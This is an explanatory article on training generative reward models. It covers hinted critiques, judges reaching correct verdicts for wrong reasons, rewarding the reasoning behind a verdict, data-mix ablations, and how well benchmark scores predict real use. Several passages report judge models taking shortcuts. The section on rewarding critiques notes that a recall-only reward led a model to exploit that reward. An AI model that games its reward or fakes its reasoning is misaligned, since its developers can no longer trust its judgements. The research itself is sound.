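Liu and colleagues used both methods for DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-V2.5 judged each item three times without a hint. As in the reinforcement learning stage, a critique passed if it scored the best response above all the others or, for an item with a single response, gave a score equal to the label. If all three critiques passed, Liu and colleagues dropped the item as too easy.

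With a hint, the prompt also contains the index of the best response, such as "2" for the second. DeepSeek-V2.5 then writes one critique, which has to pass the same rule. This method doesn't filter out easy items, so an item that was too easy for the first method can still supply a critique. When there is only one response, the index is always 1, so the hint as the paper defines it doesn't reveal whether that response is correct.

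The two methods favour different items. If DeepSeek-V2.5 judges an item correctly with probability p on each attempt, three attempts without a hint give 3p correct critiques on average. Dropping the items with three successes removes 3p³ of these, which leaves 3p(1 − p²):

| Chance of a correct verdict | Critiques kept per item, without a hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1.13 |
| 90% | 0.51 |

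Hinted sampling produces about one critique per item regardless of difficulty, as long as the model follows the hint. On items with a 10% chance of success, roughly three quarters of the critiques would therefore come from hinted sampling.

### One item, four critiques

Take the coin problem again, which asks for the probability of at least two heads in three tosses. Response 1 lists all eight sequences, forgets to count the one with three heads, and answers 3/8. Response 2 answers 1/2, so the label prefers it. These critiques are invented:

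| Hint | Critique | Scores | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Response 1 is more thorough because it lists every sequence. | 8, 6 | No, wrong verdict |
| None | Both responses are clear and reach a plausible answer. | 7, 7 | No, tie |
| None | Four of the eight sequences have at least two heads. Response 1 counts only three. | 3, 9 | Yes |
| "2" | Response 2 is accurate and well reasoned, while response 1 contains a mistake. | 3, 9 | Yes |

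The last two critiques have the same scores, and both become training examples. But the one written with the hint doesn't identify the mistake, and its wording would fit almost any pair in which the second response is better.

Liu and colleagues noticed that hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts of this kind, especially on reasoning tasks, but they don't report how often. Shortcuts are likely on these tasks because checking a solution takes several steps, and the hint makes those steps unnecessary. DeepSeek-GRM gets no hint in use, so if it imitates these critiques, it may label a response as mistaken without checking it.

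Accepting only critiques that reach the right verdict doesn't screen out unsound reasoning when the judge has been shown the answer. Suppose a judge that hasn't seen the answer writes 100 critiques, of which 40 are sound and reach the right verdict, while the other 60 are unsound and reach it half the time by luck. The rule accepts 70 critiques, and 57% of those are sound. When the judge is shown the answer, nearly all 100 pass. If seeing the answer changes only the verdicts, about 40% of the accepted critiques are sound, the same share as before filtering.

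But the hint may also improve the critiques. A model told that response 2 is better may recount the sequences and find the missing one. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

### What the two kinds of critique added

Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model with one kind of critique, both, or neither:

| Critiques used in fine-tuning | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
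|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Only without a hint | 83.0 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Only hinted | 82.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Neither | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Both kinds, then reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Neither, then reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 63.2 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

(The averages are the published ones. The four scores in the second row actually average 67.7.)

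Hinted critiques helped despite the shortcuts. On their own, they raised the average by 1.3 points. Adding them to the other critiques raised it by another 0.8 points, or 1.1 with the corrected average.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the critiques written without a hint seem more important, perhaps because of the shortcuts, but the evidence is thin. The two kinds differ by only 0.3 points on the corrected average. The paper also doesn't give the number of critiques of each kind, so the comparison can't separate quality from quantity. And shortcuts should do the most harm on PPE Correctness, where the tasks are verifiable, yet the model trained only on hinted critiques did slightly better there.

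Reinforcement learning reduced the benefit of the example critiques from 2.7 points to 1.2. During this stage, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own critiques without a hint, so a shortcut that leads to the wrong verdict lowers its reward. But a shortcut that reaches the right verdict by luck still receives the full reward.

Liu and colleagues left hinted critiques out of the training data for their scalar helper model, which predicts whether a critique reached the right verdict. The helper needs plenty of both right and wrong verdicts, and hinted critiques would supply few wrong ones.

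### Preference strength as a hint

For HelpSteer2 items, the hint also included how much better the annotators had judged the chosen response to be, which could help DeepSeek-V2.5 choose suitable scores. For example, scores of 9 and 2 make sense if the polite note about the dog is "much better" than the threat, while 8 and 7 would suit a polite note that is only "slightly better" than a clumsy but friendly one.

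The acceptance rule tests only the order of the scores, though, so it would also accept 8 and 7 for the threat. The reward in the second stage ignores the size of the gap too, so even if DeepSeek-GRM learns to express the strength of a preference during fine-tuning, the later training does nothing to maintain it.

No experiment isolates the effect of the strength hints, because the version without hinted critiques also lacks these hints. Their effect is probably small, since HelpSteer2-Preference has only 7,118 pairs, and one hinted critique for each would make up less than 4% of the 186,000.

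### The origin of the method

The idea of revealing the answer goes back to a method for teaching a language model to reason. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with questions whose answers were known but which had no written explanations. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The model explains and answers each question. The researchers keep the explanations that lead to the right answer.
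2. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer and writes an explanation that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this "rationalization".
3. They remove the answer from the prompt, so that the training example looks as if the model had found the explanation unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original model on both sets of explanations and use the result in the next round.

Without the second step, the model never learns from the questions it fails, and progress eventually stops. In one example from the paper, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct among five options. The sample explanation is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout and that a cart "makes the most sense". Even this explanation, which the model was supposed to imitate, comes close to asserting the answer without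 a reason.

With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. This nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly. On arithmetic problems, rationalization made learning especially fast.

But Zelikman and colleagues also warned that tasks where guesses are often correct, such as binary decisions, produce many poor explanations. Judging a preference pair is such a task, since a random guess succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 20% when there are five options. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) nevertheless used the filter from the first step to train judges, keeping the explanations that reach the labelled verdict.

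### RM-R1 corrects failed judgements

Chen, Li and colleagues used hints more sparingly in *RM-R1* (May 2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged each pair without seeing the label. About 25% of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on harder chat requests. For each wrong verdict, OpenAI's o3 received the original prompt, Claude's judgement and the correct verdict, and wrote a new judgement. The finished set has about 8,700 examples, so o3 wrote roughly 2,200 of them.

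Chen and colleagues chose the order of the two models because they had noticed that Claude was better on easy tasks and accounted for safety, while o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to favor helpfulness over safety.

The format of the judgements also makes shortcuts harder. For a chat request, the judge has to write weighted criteria and justify them before it compares the responses. For a reasoning task, it has to solve the problem first, so a judgement of the coin problem would need a solution as well as a claim that response 1 contains a mistake. But a model that has seen the verdict could still work backwards to a solution that fits.

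To test the value of the written judgements, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a 32-billion-parameter model on the full judgements and another on the verdicts alone, using the same pairs. The full judgements raised the score on RMB from 66.9 to 72.0 and on RM-Bench from 74.8 to 76.3, but made almost no difference on RewardBench (89.0 against 88.8).

After reinforcement learning, the model first trained on these examples scored 91.4 on RewardBench, and one that had skipped them scored 90.8. The reasoning score fell from 96.3 to 95.2, although Chen and colleagues say the examples helped in every area. They didn't test a version without o3's corrections, so the hint's contribution is again unknown.

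### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason even without a hint, and training that checks only the verdict will still reward it. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. One response sympathises and offers a few tips in a bulleted list. The other explains the role of the amygdala and advises more practice. The judge correctly picks the first, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan. A chatbot trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points rather than to sympathise.

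Chen and colleagues illustrate the quality of RM-R1's judgements with a case that has a smaller flaw of this kind. A user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and RM-R1 correctly prefers the second of two answers. One of its reasons is that the first answer lists vision loss, which RM-R1 calls untypical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

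*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often models reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique, by comparing their critiques with the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators gave for their choices. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small version of RM-R1. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where there are many possible answers and bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one.

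Lai and colleagues also used HelpSteer3, but compared the critiques with reference critiques that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had compiled from the annotators' reasons. By this standard, only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had a flawed critique, less than half the other estimate. These percentages evidently depend heavily on the comparison method, so they are more useful for ranking models within one study.

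One such ranking includes two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. One version learned from the judgements by Claude and o3 before reinforcement learning, and 33% of its correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The figure was 51% for the other version, which went straight to reinforcement learning. Their accuracy was similar, at 75.1% and 73.2%. The example judgements may have improved the first version's reasoning, but the two versions also started from different base models.

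### Rewarding critiques that match people's reasons

One remedy is to reward the critique as well as the verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus of up to 1 if the critique also matches the human one. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and compares them using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

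Precision is the share of the model's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the model made. The model earns the bonus if F1 is above 0.5.

Suppose an annotator rejected the threatening note about the dog because it is hostile and would sour relations with the neighbour. A critique that calls the note hostile, too short and lacking a greeting has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2. Its F1 is 0.4, so it earns no bonus. A critique that mentions only the hostility has a precision of 1, which raises its F1 to 0.67. Both critiques have a recall of 1/2, so rewarding recall alone wouldn't penalise the trivial complaints. The researchers found that doing so tended to encourage the model to exploit the reward.

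This check depends on the human critique. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it compared main points with a human critique, and 49% of the time without one.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques, though. Giving the bonus only on HelpSteer3 items made the reward model worse than giving no bonus, possibly because items with and without human critiques then had inconsistent rewards. The researchers instead trained a scalar helper model, MetaRM, on HelpSteer3 to predict the reward, and used its predictions on the other datasets. They kept updating MetaRM during training, because a fixed helper became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

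The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8, but its individual scores don't support this.) A chatbot trained with the improved reward model won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only version. Each training step took 26% longer.

The critiques also had a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 after verdict-only training. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

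### Withholding the reward for bad reasons

The Chinese company StepFun used a similar check in developing a 196-billion-parameter language model. According to its February 2026 technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash*, a verifier also called MetaRM reduces the reward model's training reward when a correct preference comes from flawed logic. In a comparison over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, adding MetaRM to the reward model improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

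Lai and colleagues describe such a verifier in more detail. It extracts the differences that decide the case, such as a factual error, from a reference critique, then checks whether the reward model's critique mentions them. The reward is 1 if the critique passes and the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than a bonus, because a right verdict earns nothing if the critique fails.

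They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, with and without this check. "Wrong reason" in the table is the percentage of correct verdicts whose critique failed the check:

| Training | HelpSteer3, accuracy | HelpSteer3, wrong reason | RewardBench 2, accuracy | RewardBench 2, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 |
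| Reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 |

Training on verdicts alone made the model slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. This side effect may not be general. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong reasons barely changed, falling from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rising from 24.6% to 25.9% on RewardBench 2. Checking the reasons reduced the share of wrong ones at both model sizes.

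Part of that reduction may come from the choice of reference. Apart from HelpSteer3, the training datasets had only labels, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote their reference critiques after seeing the label. Those references are therefore hinted critiques too, and a reward model could go unrewarded for a valid reason that Gemini 3 Pro had left out. Gemini 3 Pro also decided which critiques passed in the tests. Its own critiques had the lowest failure rate of any model on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%, so the measure probably favours critiques that resemble its own.

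The gains in accuracy are better evidence because they don't depend on these references. The results for chatbots trained with the two 14-billion-parameter reward models are also better evidence. The chatbots averaged 61.7 on eight tests with the check and 59.4 without it.

These groups all check the reasons during reinforcement learning, but the same check could filter hinted critiques before fine-tuning. In the coin example, checking against a reference that mentions the sequence with three heads would remove the hinted critique and keep the one that found the error. Such a reference is hard to get without paying a person to write it, because a model that writes it after seeing the label may take the same shortcut.

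## What does each kind of data add, and how should they be mixed?

The most direct way to find out what one kind of data contributes is to train the same reward model with and without it. Each comparison requires another training run, which for DeepSeek-GRM-27B took about 35 hours on 128 A100 chips.

### Leaving out the mathematics data

Liu and colleagues removed everything based on MATH from their training set and trained two sizes of DeepSeek-GRM again. These are the RewardBench scores:

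| Part of RewardBench | 27B, with MATH | 27B, without | 16B, with MATH | 16B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.1 | 96.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| Chat Hard | 78.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 63.4 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Reasoning | 83.8 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 86.0 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

(The 27B model's four scores without MATH actually average 83.6.)

Surprisingly, the mathematics data helped more on Chat Hard than on Reasoning, probably because mathematics pairs and Chat Hard both require the reward model to judge more than how good a response seems at first. Chat Hard includes fluent responses that miss the point of the request, like the earlier note about loud music. The right and wrong solutions in a mathematics pair often look equally competent, so the reward model has to check their content.

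On the easier Chat pairs, a general impression is usually enough to pick the better response, and a model that looks for faults may find some in it. But the 27B model's gain without MATH is only about seven of the 358 Chat pairs, which could be chance. The 16B model gained about 15.

Liu and colleagues removed the MATH preference pairs, single-response labels and critiques together, so their experiment can't show which of these mattered. Removing them also made the training set smaller, so replacing the MATH items with an equal number of other items would be a fairer test. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit came from having checked answers or from the subject matter.

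Some evidence suggests that the benefit of mathematics data comes from its subject rather than from checked answers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models on votes from public forums, treating the answer with more net upvotes as "chosen". A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3 on RewardBench and 62.9 on PPE Preference, while one trained on all of StackExchange scored 84.4 and 62.8. No program had checked the mathematics answers, although voters presumably cared about correctness as well as clarity.

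The choice of forum made a larger difference. With 800,000 pairs from each, Reddit gave a RewardBench score of 77.0 and Quora 69.0.

### Adding one kind at a time

If mathematics pairs improve judgements of chat, a builder might be tempted to use nothing else. Sun and colleagues tested this with their S2J model, adding three kinds of data in turn:

| Training data | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
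|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics pairs | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics and knowledge pairs | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Both, plus human preferences from HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

Training on mathematics pairs alone made the model worse at predicting what people prefer. Adding human preferences more than reversed this. It also raised the score on verifiable tasks, possibly because PPE Correctness includes code and instruction-following, which the mathematics pairs don't cover.

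Sun and colleagues tested on at most 512 pairs from each subset, so differences of 2 or 3 points on PPE Preference may be chance. The fall and recovery there are larger. The amount of data may also have grown with each addition, which would favour the full mix. Still, I see no conflict with DeepSeek's result.

 Liu and colleagues removed mathematics from a broad mix, whereas Sun and colleagues started with mathematics and nothing else.

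### The same data in different models

DeepSeek's scalar model scores higher than DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness but lower on RMB, although the two were trained on nearly the same labels. The table breaks down the scores within each test, and its last column gives DeepSeek-GRM's results when the prompt includes the reference answer.

| Part of PPE Correctness | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM with reference |
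|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8 | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 73.2 | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 56.8 | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 66.0 | 59.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 66.7 | 59.8 | 91.6 |

Without a reference, DeepSeek-GRM does no better than guessing on code, which accounts for over half of its deficit. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the responses, while a generative model has to reason well enough to examine them.

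The gap on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness. On helpfulness pairs the scalar model is slightly ahead (83.0 against 80.5), but on harmlessness pairs it scores 51.0, close to chance, against 76.1 for DeepSeek-GRM. The scalar model apparently learned little about safety from the preference data. DeepSeek-GRM can also draw on its general instruction data, and the criteria it writes for each request may cover safety. Safety pairs would therefore be a sensible addition to the scalar model's training data, while DeepSeek-GRM has more room to improve on code.

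*Reward Reasoning Model* offers a closer comparison because its DirectJudge models use the same base models and training data as its main models but give a verdict without reasoning first. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised the Reasoning score on RewardBench from 90.9 to 98.3 but lowered Chat Hard from 85.1 to 81.1. At 7 billion, it raised Reasoning from 79.5 to 90.0 but lowered Safety from 85.5 to 80.7. So even with the same training data, a change that helps on verifiable tasks can lower accuracy elsewhere.

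### Finding the answer and using it

The reference answers change which subjects are hardest for DeepSeek-GRM. GPQA is among its worst subjects without them and its best with them. This supports the earlier explanation that DeepSeek-GRM makes errors on verifiable tasks mostly because it lacks the correct answer. It improves least on checkable instructions, probably because many different responses can satisfy an instruction, so a single reference isn't enough to judge them all.

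Sun and colleagues ran the same test on several judges of differing ability, and all of them reached about 95% when the prompt included the correct answer. Adding more preference pairs is an inefficient way to supply knowledge the base model lacks, so a stronger base model may help more.

But even a judge that can solve a problem may misjudge responses to it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, judges misjudged between 14% and 37% of the problems they could solve on their own. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the matching point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Putting x = 4 into the equation gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this on its own, but as a judge it praised a response that gave 4 as the answer and criticised the one that gave 10.

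Some of the measured gap probably comes from lucky guesses, since a multiple-choice question counts as solved if the model picks the right option. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged 44.5% of the questions it had "solved", not far from the 50% expected from random guessing.

S2J addresses the gap by making the judge write its own solution before giving a verdict. Half of the training reward depends on the solution and half on the verdict. For open-ended requests, a separate scalar reward model scores the judge's solution. The solution earns its half of the reward if its score is closer to the chosen response's score than to the rejected response's. If the scalar model ranks the chosen and rejected responses in the wrong order, only the verdict counts.

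| What earns a reward | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3% |
| Own solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1% |

Rewarding the model only for its solutions made it a worse judge, but adding that reward to the usual one helped. Builders can therefore use reference answers to grade the judge's working as well as to label pairs, provided they keep the answers after making the pairs.

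### How many pairs are enough?

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 constructed pairs, less than a tenth of the 237,000 items in DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage. They credit J1's better results partly to the quality of their pairs, but the base models differ too:

| Model | Pairs or items | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 69.5 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
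| J1, 8B | 22,000 | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 237,000 | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | – | 85.4 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1, 70B | 22,000 | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 |

About half of J1-70B's lead over DeepSeek-GRM on PPE comes from its base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE before J1's training. The 8B version is better evidence that small datasets can work, because it nearly matches DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench and PPE Correctness with less than a third of the parameters.

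The counts also leave out earlier training. J1 started from chat models that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, while DeepSeek-GRM started from a base model and had to learn this skill from its general instruction data. When Liu and colleagues left that data out of the fine-tuning stage, the average over four benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 63.3, and PPE Correctness fell from 59.6 to 51.5, barely above guessing. That is twice the loss from leaving out all the example critiques. General instruction data may be the most valuable part of the recipe, at least for a model not yet trained on any.

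The training method also matters. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, learned from the same 22,000 pairs by direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed examples of better and worse judgements. J1 instead writes new judgements throughout training. At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner averaged 54.1 on PPE, below the untrained model's 55.5, while J1 averaged 59.8.

J1's training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but only 0.4 on PPE Preference. The larger model seems to have learned little about people's tastes from the constructed pairs. The comparison doesn't separate the 17,000 chat pairs from the 5,000 mathematics pairs, so it can't show which produced the gains. Whitehouse and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter judge to the 2026 version of J1. It was also trained only on synthetic data, and it beat OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on some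 benchmarks.

### Mixing ratios

A builder doesn't have to use each source in proportion to its size. *Reward Reasoning Model* drew its samples from four sources in the ratio 5:1:1:1 for the 32-billion-parameter model and left one source out for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Source | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of samples, 32B | Share of samples, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 80,000 | 19% | 62.5% | 71% |
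| Tülu 3 preferences | 80,000 | 19% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Tülu 3 requests, labelled by GPT-4o | 80,000 | 19% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Questions with known answers | 180,000 | 43% | 12.5% | 0% |

The verifiable pairs are the largest group but supply only an eighth of the 32B model's samples. Training samples each Skywork pair about 11 times as often as each verifiable pair. This keeps the verifiable pairs, which are easy to expand, from dominating the mix.

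The 7B model, trained without the verifiable pairs, chose the correct response in 88.0% of the MATH pairs in PPE, compared with 86.0% for J1-70B. Its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason about mathematics from a much stronger model. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the training raised the base model's score on PPE Correctness from 61.0 to 64.6 but lowered its score on PPE Preference from 59.8 to 58.8. So general preference data can improve judgements of correctness when the base model already has the necessary skill.

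These results don't show that 5:1:1:1 is a good ratio. The 32B model scored higher on the same MATH pairs (94.3%), but it is also much larger. Retraining it with a different share of verifiable pairs would separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of model size.

### Selecting pairs by difficulty

Easy pairs waste computation in reinforcement learning. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-GRM, compares rewards within a group of judgements on the same item, so the model learns nothing from the item if the judgements are all right or all wrong. DeepSeek-GRM uses groups of four. When it judges an item correctly half the time, 88% of groups contain both right and wrong judgements. This falls to 34% at 90% accuracy and 4% at 99%. Very hard items have the same problem, since only 34% of groups are mixed at 10% accuracy.

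Liu and colleagues' filter, which drops items that a small model judges correctly three times out of three, removes only the easy end. Hu and colleagues selected from both ends for CE-RM, starting with the 80,000 pairs in Skywork's preference collection:

1. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, judges each pair several times. Pairs that it gets right more than 60% of the time drop out, leaving about 29,000.
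2. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, identifies the type of task, and the researchers sample about 12,000 pairs that are spread as evenly as possible across the types.
3. Qwen3-Max writes three sets of criteria for each request and scores both responses three times under each set. A pair stays if, under at least one set, every score for the chosen response is higher than every score for the rejected one. About 5,700 pairs remain for reinforcement learning.

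The last step matters because the first one, like Liu and colleagues' filter, raises the share of wrong labels. If 5% of the original labels, or 4,000, are wrong and nearly all survive, they make up about 14% of the 29,000. Qwen3-Max should remove most of these, because a strong judge is unlikely to rank a pair the wrong way in all nine comparisons. But the step also removes correctly labelled pairs that Qwen3-Max misjudges.

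CE-RM has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a small fraction of the data used for DeepSeek-GRM, but it scored higher on both RewardBench (89.0) and PPE Correctness (69.7). It also had a newer base model and a different training method. Training it on 5,700 randomly chosen pairs would show how much selecting pairs by difficulty contributed.

### More data helps some judgements more than others

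Wang and colleagues studied the opposite approach, using as many pairs as possible with little selection. They collected 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained scalar models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 sets of test pairs, which they sorted into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Effect of more training data |
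|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Inserted factual errors, fluent answers that miss the request | Loss falls steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Mathematics, code, exam questions | Loss falls on every test at 72B, on only some at 7B and on none at 1.5B |
| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness | Loss soon stops falling, or rises |

The adversarial group includes much of Chat Hard, the category where performance fell most when Liu and colleagues removed the MATH data. Many kinds of data, even forum votes, seem to improve a reward model's ability to spot plausible but flawed responses.

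Disagreement between people explains part of the result on subjective tests. If a quarter of the labels go against the majority for reasons that no model can predict, the average loss can't fall below 0.562, and more data won't help a model that has already reached that limit.

Wang and colleagues point to style as another cause. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. More data improved the second figure without lowering the first, so the model relied less on length. This lowers its score on tests whose labels favour long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model beat the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests. Even after this adjustment, more training data didn't help, so style can't be the whole explanation.

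Forum votes can also serve as a first stage of training, before a smaller set of more carefully made labels. Wang and colleagues trained 72B reward models on three preference datasets, with and without this first stage. The objective scores below are averages over eight tests.

| Second-stage data | Pairs | Objective tests, without forum stage | Objective tests, with it | PPE Preference, without | PPE Preference, with |
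|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, a mix of public datasets | 800,000 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

The forum stage helped most with the smallest dataset. It did little for safety: the average safety score rose by 0.9 points with HelpSteer2 and fell by 0.4 with each of the other two datasets. A builder with a few thousand careful human comparisons could gain a lot from forum votes but would still need separate safety data. When 800,000 varied pairs were already available, 15 million more from a forum added less than a point on either measure.

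## Do better test scores mean a better reward model in use?

Most of the evidence about labelling methods is scores on tests such as RewardBench and PPE. The labels in these tests come from the same kinds of sources as the labels in training data: answer checkers, people's votes, other models and deliberately worsened answers. A high score can therefore mean that a reward model judges well, or only that its training labels resemble the test's.

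### How the tests get their labels

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes both halves of PPE. For PPE Correctness, the researchers drew questions from five existing benchmarks (MATH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MBPP-Plus and IFEval). Each of four chat models answered a separate random selection of up to 500 questions per benchmark, 32 times per question, and the benchmark's own checker marked the answers. The researchers usually dropped a question if the model got it right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly because rare successes may be lucky guesses. From each remaining question, they drew five pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong. PPE Preference consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena.

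Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, combine several methods in one test:

| Part | Requests | What decides which response is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | The most common answer among several models, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written guidelines, then a check by hand |
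| Focus | 495 | Construction: the wrong responses answer a slightly altered request |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers, who wrote questions with several right answers |

Outside Ties, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. In the instructions part, all four responses come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. A rude note is therefore less likely to beat a polite one merely because it has the right number of sentences.

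### Scoring well by matching the labels

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of preference data, starting from five chat models. The Tülu 3 collection has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs. With every starting model, the Skywork data gave a higher score on Focus (by 7 to 22 points) and the Tülu data gave a higher score on Factuality (by 9 to 13 points).

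Both results fit how the labels were made. Skywork's set includes about 8,500 OffsetBias pairs, whose rejected responses look well formed but contain a specific flaw, much like those in Focus. GPT-4o labelled all the Tülu pairs and also helped to label Factuality. The collections differ in many other ways, so shared labelling methods may explain only part of the gaps.

A fault in a reward model can even raise its test score. If the test's checker rejects correct answers written in ordinary language, it will wrongly mark them as worse than correct bare formulas. A reward model that learned the same preference from a similar checker will score higher on those pairs than one that rates both answers equally.

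PPE's programming pairs have a simpler weakness, which is that the correct response is usually the shorter one. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always prefers the longer response, and it was right on only 31% of these pairs. Always preferring the shorter response would therefore score about 69%, more than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in their comparison. DeepSeek's scalar model scored 68.8% on these pairs, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it used better evidence than length.

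### Choosing the best of several answers

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks in mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher scores on its test made better choices in mathematics and code.

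But a strong correlation across many models can hide errors in a particular comparison. These four reward models all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model and had the same learning rate and one pass over the data. The last two columns give the average benchmark scores of the chosen responses and of a chat model after reinforcement learning:

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
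|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, first run | 78.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu, second run | 78.7 | 58.9 | 63.4 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Either version of RewardBench would lead someone to pick Skywork's collection over the other, but Skywork's did worse in both uses. PPE Preference ranks the two correctly, though by a small margin.

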